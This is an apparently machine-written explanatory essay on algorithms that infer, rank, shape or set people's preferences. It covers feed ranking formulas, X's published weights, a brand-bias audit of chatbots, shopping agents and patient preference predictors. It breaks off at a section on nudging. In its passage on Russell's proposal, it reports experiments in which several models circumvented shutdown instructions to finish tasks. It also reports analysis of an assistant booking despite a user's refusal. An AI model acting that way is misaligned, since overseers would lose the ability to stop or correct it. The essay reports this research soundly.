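# Whether algorithms should set or shape people's preferences on their behalf

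## How machines infer, rank and shape what people want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to each one. Engineers built the first modern recommenders in the early 1990s to sort email and online news. Recommenders now choose what appears in social media feeds, film menus, shop pages and advertising slots. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) lists Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Apple News, Amazon, Spotify, Netflix and Tinder among the apps that use them and that billions of people rely on daily. Chatbots now do some of the same work. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT which electric car to buy gets an ordered list of a few models.

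All these systems work from an estimate of what people want, which may be wrong. Ranking a person's options by that estimate may also change what the person later wants, and some systems act on the estimate without asking. People disagree about how much of this is acceptable. Some want machines to learn human preferences as well as they can and serve them. Others would let machines steer people towards better choices than they would make unaided. A more suspicious group holds that people should form their own preferences, and a fourth mainly wants restraint when software makes decisions about people.

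### Four things a machine can do with a preference

The dispute is easier to follow once four acts are kept apart: inferring a preference, ranking options by it, shaping it and setting it.

A machine infers a preference when it uses evidence to estimate which of two things a person wants more. For example, if a listener skips every track with a long guitar solo, a music service lowers its estimate of the chance that the listener will finish the next one. Ranking orders options by these estimates. A takeaway app might list Thai restaurants first for a customer who has ordered Thai food four Fridays in a row.

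Shaping means changing what a person wants, whether or not anyone intended the change. In *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, Mineo (2026) collected the views of Harvard faculty on recommendation algorithms. Emily Weinstein, a faculty member who studies how teenagers use technology, described a 16-year-old whose feed is full of posts urging marriage at 18 and children by 20. The girl told Weinstein that this is not everybody's reality, but that the feed makes it look as if it should be. If the posts change when she wants to marry, the feed has shaped her preference.

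A machine goes further and sets a preference when it determines what counts as the person's preference and acts on it without asking. A grocery assistant does this when it selects oat milk as the household's choice, orders it and charges the card. A more serious example, from medicine, is software that predicts what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Automated decisions on bail or benefits are similar, though they may not take the person's wishes into account at all.

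Inferring, ranking and shaping what people want often happen together, but they don't have to. A billboard can shape people's wants without collecting any information about them, and a film service can predict someone's taste correctly for years without changing it. So an objection to one of these acts may not apply to the others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose views Mineo also collected, likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one recommends a new book on constitutional law. He worries about algorithms that exploit a person's lack of information or their behavioural biases, such as a focus on the short term. That worry is about certain ways of influencing people and gives no reason to object to accurate predictions of what they want.

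### What counts as a preference

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. It differs from a belief about facts. If a commuter hears that the road is closed and switches from the bus to the train, her belief about the road has changed, but she still prefers the quicker journey.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford illustrates the gap with music, where the taste a listener professes can differ from the log of what they play. Revealed preference has high standing in economics because it seems to show what people want regardless of what they say. Stafford observes that people say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops in town and then buy their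 books online. Stafford grants that there is some truth in trusting behaviour over words, but not the whole truth. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from CHAI, a research centre on AI and human values, makes the stronger claim that watching people's choices cannot establish what they want or what is best for them.

Engineers draw a similar distinction between implicit and explicit feedback. As Schnabel (2020) explains, a system gathers implicit feedback passively, by recording clicks, hovering or scrolling, and explicit feedback by asking people to rate or label items. Passive collection takes no effort from users, but it gives them little control over which of their actions count, and it yields nothing about newcomers who have not yet done anything (the cold-start problem). Ratings avoid some of these problems but require effort. The engineers' distinction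 does not quite match the economists'. Tapping "like" is a deliberate signal, but it is also behaviour, and people sometimes like a cousin's holiday photographs out of politeness.

People also have desires about their own desires, called second-order desires. The idea comes into this debate mainly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His standard case is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. Brown adds the case of a lawyer who took up law to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire on reflection and would rather paint.

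A meta-preference is a preference about what one's preferences should be or how they should change, which makes it somewhat broader than a second-order desire. Suppose a woman watches poker videos past midnight. Her revealed preference is for the videos, but her stated preference, when asked the next morning, is for sleep. She also has a second-order desire that the videos didn't tempt her. She might be glad if her sister talked her out of the habit but resent the app for quietly withholding the videos to the same end. That last attitude is a meta-preference about how her wants may change, and it doesn't appear in any record of her viewing.

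### How a feed selects its posts

Platforms keep many details of their recommenders private, but the general design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a four-stage pipeline, reconstructed from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

The ranking process begins with moderation. Automated filters look for items that the law or the platform's rules forbid, such as copyright violations, hate speech, nudity or coordinated fake activity. They remove some items and flag others so that a later stage can rank them lower. Moderation usually treats all users alike, but every later stage is personalized.

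Candidate selection then cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to about 500 that the user might plausibly care about. Where people follow accounts, the candidates can be what those accounts have posted since the user last logged in, plus strong earlier items the user has not yet seen. Services without a "follow" button, such as Netflix or Google News, typically select candidates with a smaller version of the model that later ranks them. This version needs less computation and is sometimes trained to imitate the larger model.

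The ranking stage gives each candidate post a score. Machine-learning models trained on records of past engagement, the industry's term for likes, comments, shares and other measured activity, predict how likely the user is to respond to the post in each of these ways. Brown quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's summary of the question that most social media recommenders try to answer: how did users similar to this one engage with posts similar to this post? Age, location and social connections can all help determine which users count as similar, but past behaviour carries the most weight.

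The groups a model sorts people into may not match any that people would recognise. A recent purchase of a novelty sweater may carry more weight in the model than a shared age or sex. In other cases the model reproduces a familiar category that nobody built into it. In 2018, Black Netflix users complained that the service seemed to pick films for them by race. According to Brown, the system used whatever patterns increased engagement, and these happened to track race.

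The platform scores each post separately, so the top of the list may be ten posts about the same outrage. Re-ranking corrects for this by considering the whole set. Instagram's Explore page lowers the scores of successive posts from one author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many similar videos appear within a given stretch. The user then sees the top of the list, which engineers call a slate. A separate recommender selects advertisements, which the platform inserts between the posts.

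### A scoring formula and an example

Most of the judgement in this pipeline sits in the ranking formula, which some platforms call a value model. Brown reproduces a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues. The numbers are illustrative and come from no actual platform. P stands for a predicted probability, and dwell time is how long the user looks at the post:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

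The four terms with a plus sign predict what the user will do, and the three with a minus sign estimate what kind of post it is. The formula includes those three because, as Thorburn and colleagues point out, no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

In this invented example, Post A is a friend's photograph, which people tend to like and scroll past. Post B is a provocative claim with a teasing headline. Dwell time is measured in minutes.

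| Term | Weight | Post A: prediction | Post A: points | Post B: prediction | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | 2.26 | | 2.75 |

Post B appears first. If a thousand people similar to this user saw each post, about a hundred would like A and about fifty would like B. Likes are the most direct signal of approval, but B more than makes up the difference with more comments, more shares and six more seconds of attention. Those six seconds add as much to its score as its entire lead in shares. The clickbait penalty subtracts half a point, which does not change the order.

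If the platform doubled the clickbait weight from 10 to 20, B would fall to 2.25 and A would rank first by a hundredth of a point. Units matter just as much. If dwell time were measured in seconds and the weights stayed the same, that term would add 120 points for A and 144 for B, and would outweigh everything else in the formula. Somebody has to choose these weights and units, because the prediction models only estimate how likely a comment is, not how much it should count. The formula also treats a delighted comment the same as a furious one. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of X in which outrage was counted as interest in this way.

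Platforms set their weights in several ways, according to Thorburn and colleagues. YouTube has favoured watch time, while TikTok has favoured retention (whether people come back) and time in the app. Some actions get a negative weight, such as tapping a button to see fewer posts of a kind. Facebook has varied the weights from user to user. Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to choose weights that raise an overriding measure such as retention. Engineers also revise weights when the interface changes. If a redesign makes the like button bigger, more people tap it, and each tap is then weaker evidence of what they value.

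### What X's published weights add

Until recently, outsiders could do little more than guess at the actual numbers a large platform uses to rank posts. On 13 August 2026, X, formerly Twitter, released far more of the code behind its "For You" feed than before, including the parameters that weight the signals, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In the German trade-press article *Auf GitHub*, Pensler interprets the release as a response to growing criticism of misinformation on X and of the feed's opaque influence on users.

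*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the code written with AI help, gives the most detail. X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and the ranking layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, as in the simplified formula. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link and about −234 for a report against the post. Each second of predicted viewing adds 0.004. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports the same forty-to-one ratio between copied links and likes.

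That last figure led to a claim that one report cancels 468 likes. This is a misreading of the formula, which applies the weights to the predicted probabilities that one particular viewer will take each action, not to the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to affect the score at all. A one-in-ten-thousand chance that this viewer will report the post lowers its score by about 0.023 points, which a chance of just under 5 per cent that the same viewer will like it would offset. According to the code, the weights depend partly on how common each action is, which also explains part of the gap between likes and copied links. The weights alone therefore don't show how much X values each action.

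X then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent, with a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. X can also raise one post from a little-known author to around fifteenth place, to give new material some chance of an audience. X also departs from the textbook pipeline by applying visibility rules after ranking. It selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35, so the other 15 can replace any that the rules remove.

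The weights have changed considerably over time. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that, according to a document released when Twitter published part of its code in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like, compared with ten times as much in August 2026. The comparison is rough because the model that produces the predictions has also changed. Still, it shows that a company partly decides what its feed treats as wanting something, and can revise that decision even when its users haven't changed.

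Published weights explain only part of how a feed ranks posts. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that when a trained model does the ranking, any slant towards particular kinds of content lies in what the model has learned from past likes, replies and reposts, and no longer appears as a line in the source code. If emotional and insulting posts drew more reactions in the training data, the model will predict more reactions to posts like them.

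Those reactions then become the next round of training data, and at this point ranking can start to shape what people want. A user who sees more of something has more occasions to react to it, and may also come to want it more. Experiments have begun to test whether exposure has this second effect. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that in one experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, people shifted towards conservative opinions when they switched on the "For You" feed.

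### Where these systems operate in 2026

Social media feeds are the most familiar case, and they differ in how much they depend on the user's own choices. Some draw mainly on accounts the user has chosen to follow. TikTok's "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations based on the system's estimate of what the user wants.

Film and music services use the same methods on a catalogue instead of a stream of posts. Their reach is limited, though. Figures that streaming companies supplied for a 2023 UK government report suggested that users themselves still choose about 70 per cent of the music they play. Amazon has recommended products to customers since 1998 by working out which items the same people tend to buy. A purchase is better evidence of what someone likes than a glance, because it costs money, but it may be a gift.

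Advertising uses inferences about people to benefit advertisers, who pay to reach those likely to respond. The system may infer a passing state rather than a settled preference. Brown discusses a leaked Facebook strategy document which claimed that the company could tell from posts, pictures and activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Such information would let an advertiser time its ads to people's moods. Advertising can also affect the rest of a feed. On X, the software that places ads may reorder ordinary posts after they have been ranked, so that each ad appears beside material the company considers safe for brands.

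Chatbots have grown fastest. OpenAI had about 300 million active users around the beginning of 2025 and reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Most questions people ask chatbots aren't about shopping or travel, but when people do ask for a recommendation, they usually get a short list in confident prose. Users can scroll through a feed to see more options, but they won't see the options a chatbot leaves out unless they think to ask about them.

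### An audit of brand preferences in AI assistants

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) examines what ends up on those short lists. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and a company called Stupid Human, wanted to know whether chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), keep recommending the same names regardless of who is asking.

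The researchers began with nine types of consumer from marketing research, including the budget-conscious, the health-minded and buyers who want the newest technology. For each type, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 23 questions on each of ten topics, such as hotel chains, laptops, universities and electric cars, for a total of 2,070 questions. In March 2025, working from Sweden and in English, they put every question to three assistants: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They asked each question in a fresh chat, so the assistant had only the question to go on. GPT-4o then read each answer five times and extracted the five leading recommendations by majority vote. A human reviewer merged duplicate names and checked a sample of fifteen questions per topic.

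The main measure is the share of answers in which a model's favourite name for a topic appears anywhere among those five recommendations.

| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 90.7% | Tesla, 88.9% |
| Smartphones | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 91.0% | Samsung, 100% |
| Running shoes | Nike, 85.9% | Brooks, 69.8% | Nike, 72.5% |
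| Hotel chains | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 64.4% | Marriott, 42.5% |
| Universities | Stanford, 64.4% | Stanford, 84.6% | Stanford, 48.3% |
| Weekend getaway cities | Portland, 28.0% | Asheville, 30.6% | Paris, 51.2% |

All three assistants named Tesla in roughly nine of every ten answers about electric cars, whether the question came from a bargain hunter or an environmentalist. Across the ten topics, the average share of answers that included a model's most frequent name ranged from 70.3 per cent for DeepSeek to 75.9 per cent for GPT. When the researchers repeated the exercise five times, each model's rankings of laptop brands correlated at 0.95 or higher between any two runs.

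Rienecker and colleagues take this as a sign of built-in predispositions in the models. The inclusion rates alone do not establish that, because in a market with few well-known brands, a careful human adviser listing five smartphones might also include Samsung nearly every time. The comparisons with outside data are stronger evidence. The Chinese firm BYD sells more electric cars than any other maker, yet all three assistants recommended American makers more often than Asian ones. The top ten in one prominent university ranking includes five European institutions, four American and one Asian, while the models' own top tens were mostly American. The evidence on weekend trips is weaker. The researchers compared the assistants' suggestions with the cities that international travellers visit most, but people tend to take weekend trips near home, and a model may answer a question in English as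 if the user lived in the United States.

The size of the national tilt varies more than the paper's discussion section suggests. Rienecker and colleagues write in that section that the ratios were near or above seven to one in all their comparisons, but their tables give lower figures for several topics. GPT recommended American electric-car brands about three times as often as European ones and a little over twice as often as Asian ones. For smartphones, it favoured Asian brands. DeepSeek leaned less towards the United States overall and favoured European cities for weekends away. The researchers think the American tilt most likely comes from training text in which American companies and places get most of the coverage.

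All three models have since had successors, so the percentages describe the assistants of early 2025. The audit also left out personalisation. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might adapt more closely to the person asking, or it might keep recommending Tesla. The study does show that a recommendation can look like a response to what somebody wants while depending little on who they are. In terms of the four acts, the assistants were ranking options while inferring very little about the person.

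### Agents that buy and book

How an assistant infers preferences matters more when it also makes the purchase. Companies have begun to publish common standards for such purchases, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol of 2025 and the Universal Commerce Protocol of 2026, as part of a wider effort to let AI agents find and compare products, negotiate and pay with little human involvement. A user might tell an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for under 150 euros and see nothing more until the confirmation arrives. The instruction specifies only the city and price, so the agent has to decide everything else, such as the neighbourhood, the chain and the cancellation terms. In doing so, it sets preferences that the user never expressed and may not have had.

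How far that is a problem depends on what the user has allowed the agent to do. An agent that presents three hotels and waits is still ranking options, but with permission to pay it sets the preference on the user's behalf, though the user may have granted that permission gladly and may be able to cancel. Rienecker and colleagues worry most about many agents sharing the same tendencies, since small differences in a model's behaviour could then give some sellers a systematic advantage. They also cite work showing that agents can overspend or accept unreasonable deals.

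The audit by Rienecker and colleagues cannot show how large the advantage would be, because an agent that needs one car buys only one, and a brand that appears in nine lists out of ten might come first in most of them or in hardly any. Research they cite by Allouah and colleagues examined the choice itself and found that models differed in how likely they were to pick a given product. Two households with the same tastes and instructions could therefore end up with different goods because their agents run on different models.

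## The view that machines should learn and serve people's preferences

A traveller who sends an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon probably wants the room they would have picked themselves after an evening of comparing options. Some people think machines should aim to find out what people want and give it to them. Economists have an old argument for that goal, and some computer scientists think it is the safest one to give a powerful machine. It also appeals to medical ethicists who want to know what an unconscious patient would have chosen.

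### The argument from economics

The economic idea behind this view is consumer sovereignty. According to the encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty*, W. H. Hutt coined the term in 1936 for an assumption that economists had more or less relied on since Adam Smith. It also serves as a moral standard, by which an economy is good to the extent that it fulfils its consumers' wants. The usual argument is that nobody knows what consumers want better than they do, and that their purchases reflect those wants because they have good reason to find out which products suit them. If that is right, a system that predicts someone's choices well has also learned much about what is good for them, and it can search a catalogue much faster than they can.

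The article distinguishes freedom of choice, which requires that people make their own decisions, from consumer sovereignty, which requires only that they get what they want. The distinction matters once machines do the choosing. A central authority could provide consumer sovereignty by learning people's wants from questionnaires, votes or psychological tests and then supplying the goods. A patient who lets a doctor choose the treatment also keeps their sovereignty, as long as the doctor acts in the patient's interest. The article notes that learning people's wants by such methods usually costs far more than watching them shop. Recommender systems have changed that, since a film service collects evidence of its customers' tastes by showing them films.

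But people don't always choose what is good for them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people sometimes choose for someone else's sake, and sometimes pick the worse option because of a false belief. They still accept preferences as evidence of welfare when people pursue their own interests and judge them reasonably well. A listener picking songs fits that condition better than a first-time buyer picking a house. The listener soon finds out whether a song was a mistake, and loses almost nothing if it was.

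There is some evidence that prediction helps ordinary shoppers. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* studies a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some customers personalised rankings and others a uniform list of bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. Extra purchases don't prove that anyone was better off, so the paper also uses a model of how people search to estimate consumer surplus, roughly the difference between what a product is worth to its buyer and what they pay. Personalised rankings raised estimated surplus substantially, even though the retailer's algorithm also gave some weight to profit. The estimate assumes that shoppers' choices reflect what products are worth to them, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts this.

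### Russell's proposal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a similar goal because he worries about how to control AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he criticises the standard way of building AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. People can rarely write down everything they care about, so a capable machine may achieve its stated objective at the expense of something its designers left out. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell gives the example of a machine that prevents climate change by eliminating the people who cause it.

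Russell would replace the fixed objective with three principles (restated in Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, though behaviour can mislead, as CHAI, the research centre Russell founded, warns.

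X ranks posts in its feed with a formula that fixes in advance how much a predicted reply counts. Russell's machine would instead treat a reply as a clue to what the user wants, and would revise its estimate if the user later complained about the posts.

The second principle gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob doesn't know how much the booking is worth to her. It treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely, and a negative value means she would be better off without the hotel. The average is 10 and doing nothing is worth 0, so if Rob couldn't ask, it would book.

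Now suppose Rob can ask Alice first. There is a 60 per cent chance that the hotel has a positive value for her, in which case she says yes and the average value is 30. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings that Alice prevents, which have a 40 per cent chance and an average loss of 20. Neth also considers a case where Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90.

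| | Unsure Rob | Confident Rob |
|---|---|---|
| Possible value to Alice | −40 to 60 | −10 to 90 |
| Chance that she says yes | 60% | 90% |
| Book without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Ask first | 18 | 40.5 |
| Gain from asking | 8 | 0.5 |

Russell and his co-authors proved a general version of this result. If a person approves a plan exactly when it would benefit them, and a machine's only goal is that person's benefit, asking for approval never lowers the benefit the machine expects. Asking raises the expected benefit whenever the machine estimates that the plan could either help or harm the person. The same reasoning applies to an off switch, because someone who reaches for the switch gives the machine evidence that it is doing something they don't want.

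The proof assumes that asking Alice has no downside. If each interruption took one point from Alice, the unsure Rob should still ask, but the confident Rob should book without asking. That seems sensible for hotels, but it is less reassuring if the machine is confident and wrong about something more important.

Neth's main objections concern cases where the machine gets the wrong answer or avoids asking. Suppose Rob sometimes mishears yes as no, and no as yes equally often. For the confident Rob, an error rate of about 1.2 per cent is enough to cancel the gain from asking and obeying. At 2 per cent, even after hearing Alice refuse, Rob would calculate that the hotel was worth nearly 3 points to her on average, so Rob would have a reason to book it anyway. Neth also argues that a machine designed to give special weight to the worst outcomes may choose not to ask, because answers can mislead.

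Benavoli and colleagues model a person who reasons well only within limits, and prove that a machine serving such a person stays under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want, which a model that produces a single best guess does not do. They also consider options that a person cannot compare. Someone choosing between a flat near her mother and a flat near the sea may answer differently on different days. A machine that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the reversal as irrational and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore let people say that they cannot rank two options.

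No chatbot in general use comes with Russell's guarantee. In July 2024, Russell described research software that works out what a player of the video game Minecraft is trying to build and helps build it, but said the approach was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT or Gemini. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction so that they could finish a task.

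Other critics think preferences are the wrong target even for a machine that defers perfectly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences shift with time and context. They say an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call it futile to aim at satisfying preferences without acknowledging that AI can change them. Neth adds that Rob might gain by making Alice easier to please. Russell counts this problem among the main philosophical questions his approach has yet to settle.

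### Deciding for patients who cannot answer

Rob can ask Alice what she wants, but doctors often have to treat people who cannot answer, which makes medicine an especially hard case for serving preferences. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops at home. Doctors revive her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive recording her wishes for such a situation, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted.

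In many countries the relatives of someone like S are supposed to apply the substituted judgment standard, which means choosing as the patient would choose if she could. Researchers usually test how well relatives do this by asking a competent person whether they would want, say, a ventilator in a hypothetical condition, and separately asking a relative to predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on a review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates picked by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin chosen by law.

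Even 68 per cent may overstate how well surrogates know patients' preferences, because many questions have an answer that nearly everyone gives. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of hypothetical strokes in which relatives agreed with patients 76.5 per cent of the time overall. In one scenario, which offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, relatives were right in 96 per cent of 200 pairs. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right more often than the relatives. Kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from slightly below zero to 0.18 across the four scenarios.

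Relatives' own wishes may be one reason they make mistakes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, cites similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that found a median agreement rate of 71 per cent, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion with considerably better predictions.

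### What the predictors can do

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a crude rule could predict patients' treatment choices as well as relatives could. Surveys suggested that most Americans would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Applied to every patient in the scenarios with enough data, this rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, against 78.4 per cent for relatives in the same scenarios. These cases were probably easier than average, which would explain why the relatives also did better than 68 per cent. The researchers also had to translate vague descriptions such as "unlikely" into the rule's terms. Still, the rule used no information about the individual patient, whom the relatives had often known for decades.

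Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Their patient preference predictor would use a large survey recording what people would want in various medical situations, along with their age, sex, education, religion and other characteristics. A doctor would enter an incapacitated patient's details and receive an estimate of how likely that patient was to want a treatment.

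Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning version, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted better than the participants' partners did. Because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers, this comparison is fairer than one between an algorithm and an average from older studies. However, the study covered only one yes-or-no question, and it used survey answers rather than real treatment decisions.

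Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised predictor in 2024 to tailor predictions to the individual patient. They would fine-tune a large language model, or train it further, on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Patients might also play games that make them trade one value against another. If this material was missing or incomplete, relatives could answer questions about the patient. The model would then estimate which treatment the patient would want, how strong and certain that preference was, and how much say they would want their family to have. For S, it might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

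By April 2026, the team was still working on a full prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point to the Swiss results and to a study that gave a language model interviews with particular people. They report that the model predicted those people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. It is not yet clear whether models will do as well in medicine. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that models in earlier work predicted average patient choices about 70 per cent of the time, which leaves it unclear whether they can predict how one patient differs from the rest.

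Testing the predictor on the people it is meant for is even harder. A patient in S's condition cannot confirm a prediction, and a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness.

### Whether a good guess respects the patient

Some philosophers would object to the population-based predictor even if it were more accurate than any relative. In the strictest version of this objection, as Earp and colleagues summarise it, a decision for a formerly competent person should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the person took into account, or would have. Suppose most women of S's age and background would refuse tube feeding. A prediction that S would refuse it too might be correct, but it would not rest on her reasons, since she presumably never thought that she should refuse it because women like her do.

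The personalised predictor is meant to answer this by using S's own words, but it may not fully succeed. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if S once wrote an email about a relative on life support, her family can read it in its full context and don't need a model to interpret it. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will still produce a plausible answer, which at best reflects what people like her tend to want. Starke and Jox, two of the researchers behind the Swiss predictor, had earlier raised a related worry that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its general training text.

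Earp and colleagues reply that no method gives certainty about a patient who left no instructions, and that relatives also guess, from memories of old conversations. A model could search far more material than any relative can remember, and it could show the family the email behind its answer so that they could judge how strong the evidence is. This partly answers Marchegiani's dilemma, because twenty years of messages that nobody has time to read may contain relevant evidence, but it doesn't help where no evidence exists.

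The reply works best against people who demand more accuracy of software than of families, and less well against people who care about who decides. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests, not the patient's likely choice. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some people feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

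Patients could settle part of this dispute in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people state in an advance directive whether they would rather rely on a relative or a predictor. The prediction would still be a guess, but the patient would have chosen to rely on it. Earp and colleagues welcome another suggestion, that the model draft the directive while the person is well enough to correct it.

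The chance to correct a machine matters because people's preferences can change. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a prototype agent to make care decisions for them over five rounds of medical scenarios. Nine changed at least one stated preference along the way. One participant sharply lowered their settings for pain and cost after a scenario made them think of resuscitation as a burden. A predictor trained only on that person's earlier statements would have missed the change.

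Better predictions would also not help patients whose wishes are known and ignored. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their stated preferences only 30.2 per cent of the time.

### Delegates and digital copies

Software that can stand in for a patient might also stand in for a voter or a negotiator. *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a forum essay on Russell's book *Human Compatible*, recounts his complaint that elections collect only "one byte of information" from each person every few years. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on laws for them. Such an agent could consider hundreds of bills that its owner would never read.

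The interview study that Earp and colleagues cite suggests that such copies can reproduce many of a person's opinions, but keeping to those opinions in an argument is harder. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models played people with assigned political views but drifted towards their own default positions during simulated debates. Groups of models also converged more strongly than groups of humans do, so a parliament of digital copies might reach agreement that the citizens would not. The review also cites a strategic reasoning game in which models behaved quite differently from people, which raises doubts about using them as delegates in negotiations.

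Similar doubts arise when models spend money on people's behalf. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between options and inferred from those choices how much the models would implicitly pay for particular features. They see some promise in using models for subjective decisions, but conclude that the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the description of the user need care.

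Voting can give people a reason to lie about their preferences that they don't have with a personal assistant. Benavoli and colleagues show that, in versions of their model with one person and one machine, the person has no incentive to lie about what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system that adds up many people's preferences can reward dishonesty. If the digital copies of a town's residents choose between a park and a car park by strength of feeling, a resident who mildly prefers the park does better by telling their copy that they care about nothing else.

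## The view that machines may steer people towards better choices

People sometimes want things that work against their own goals, and a machine that faithfully serves their preferences will help them get those things. Some people therefore think it is acceptable for a machine to arrange the options so that people are more likely to choose well, provided they can still refuse. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made this case for human planners in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), and Sunstein has since extended it to AI.

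### The argument for nudging

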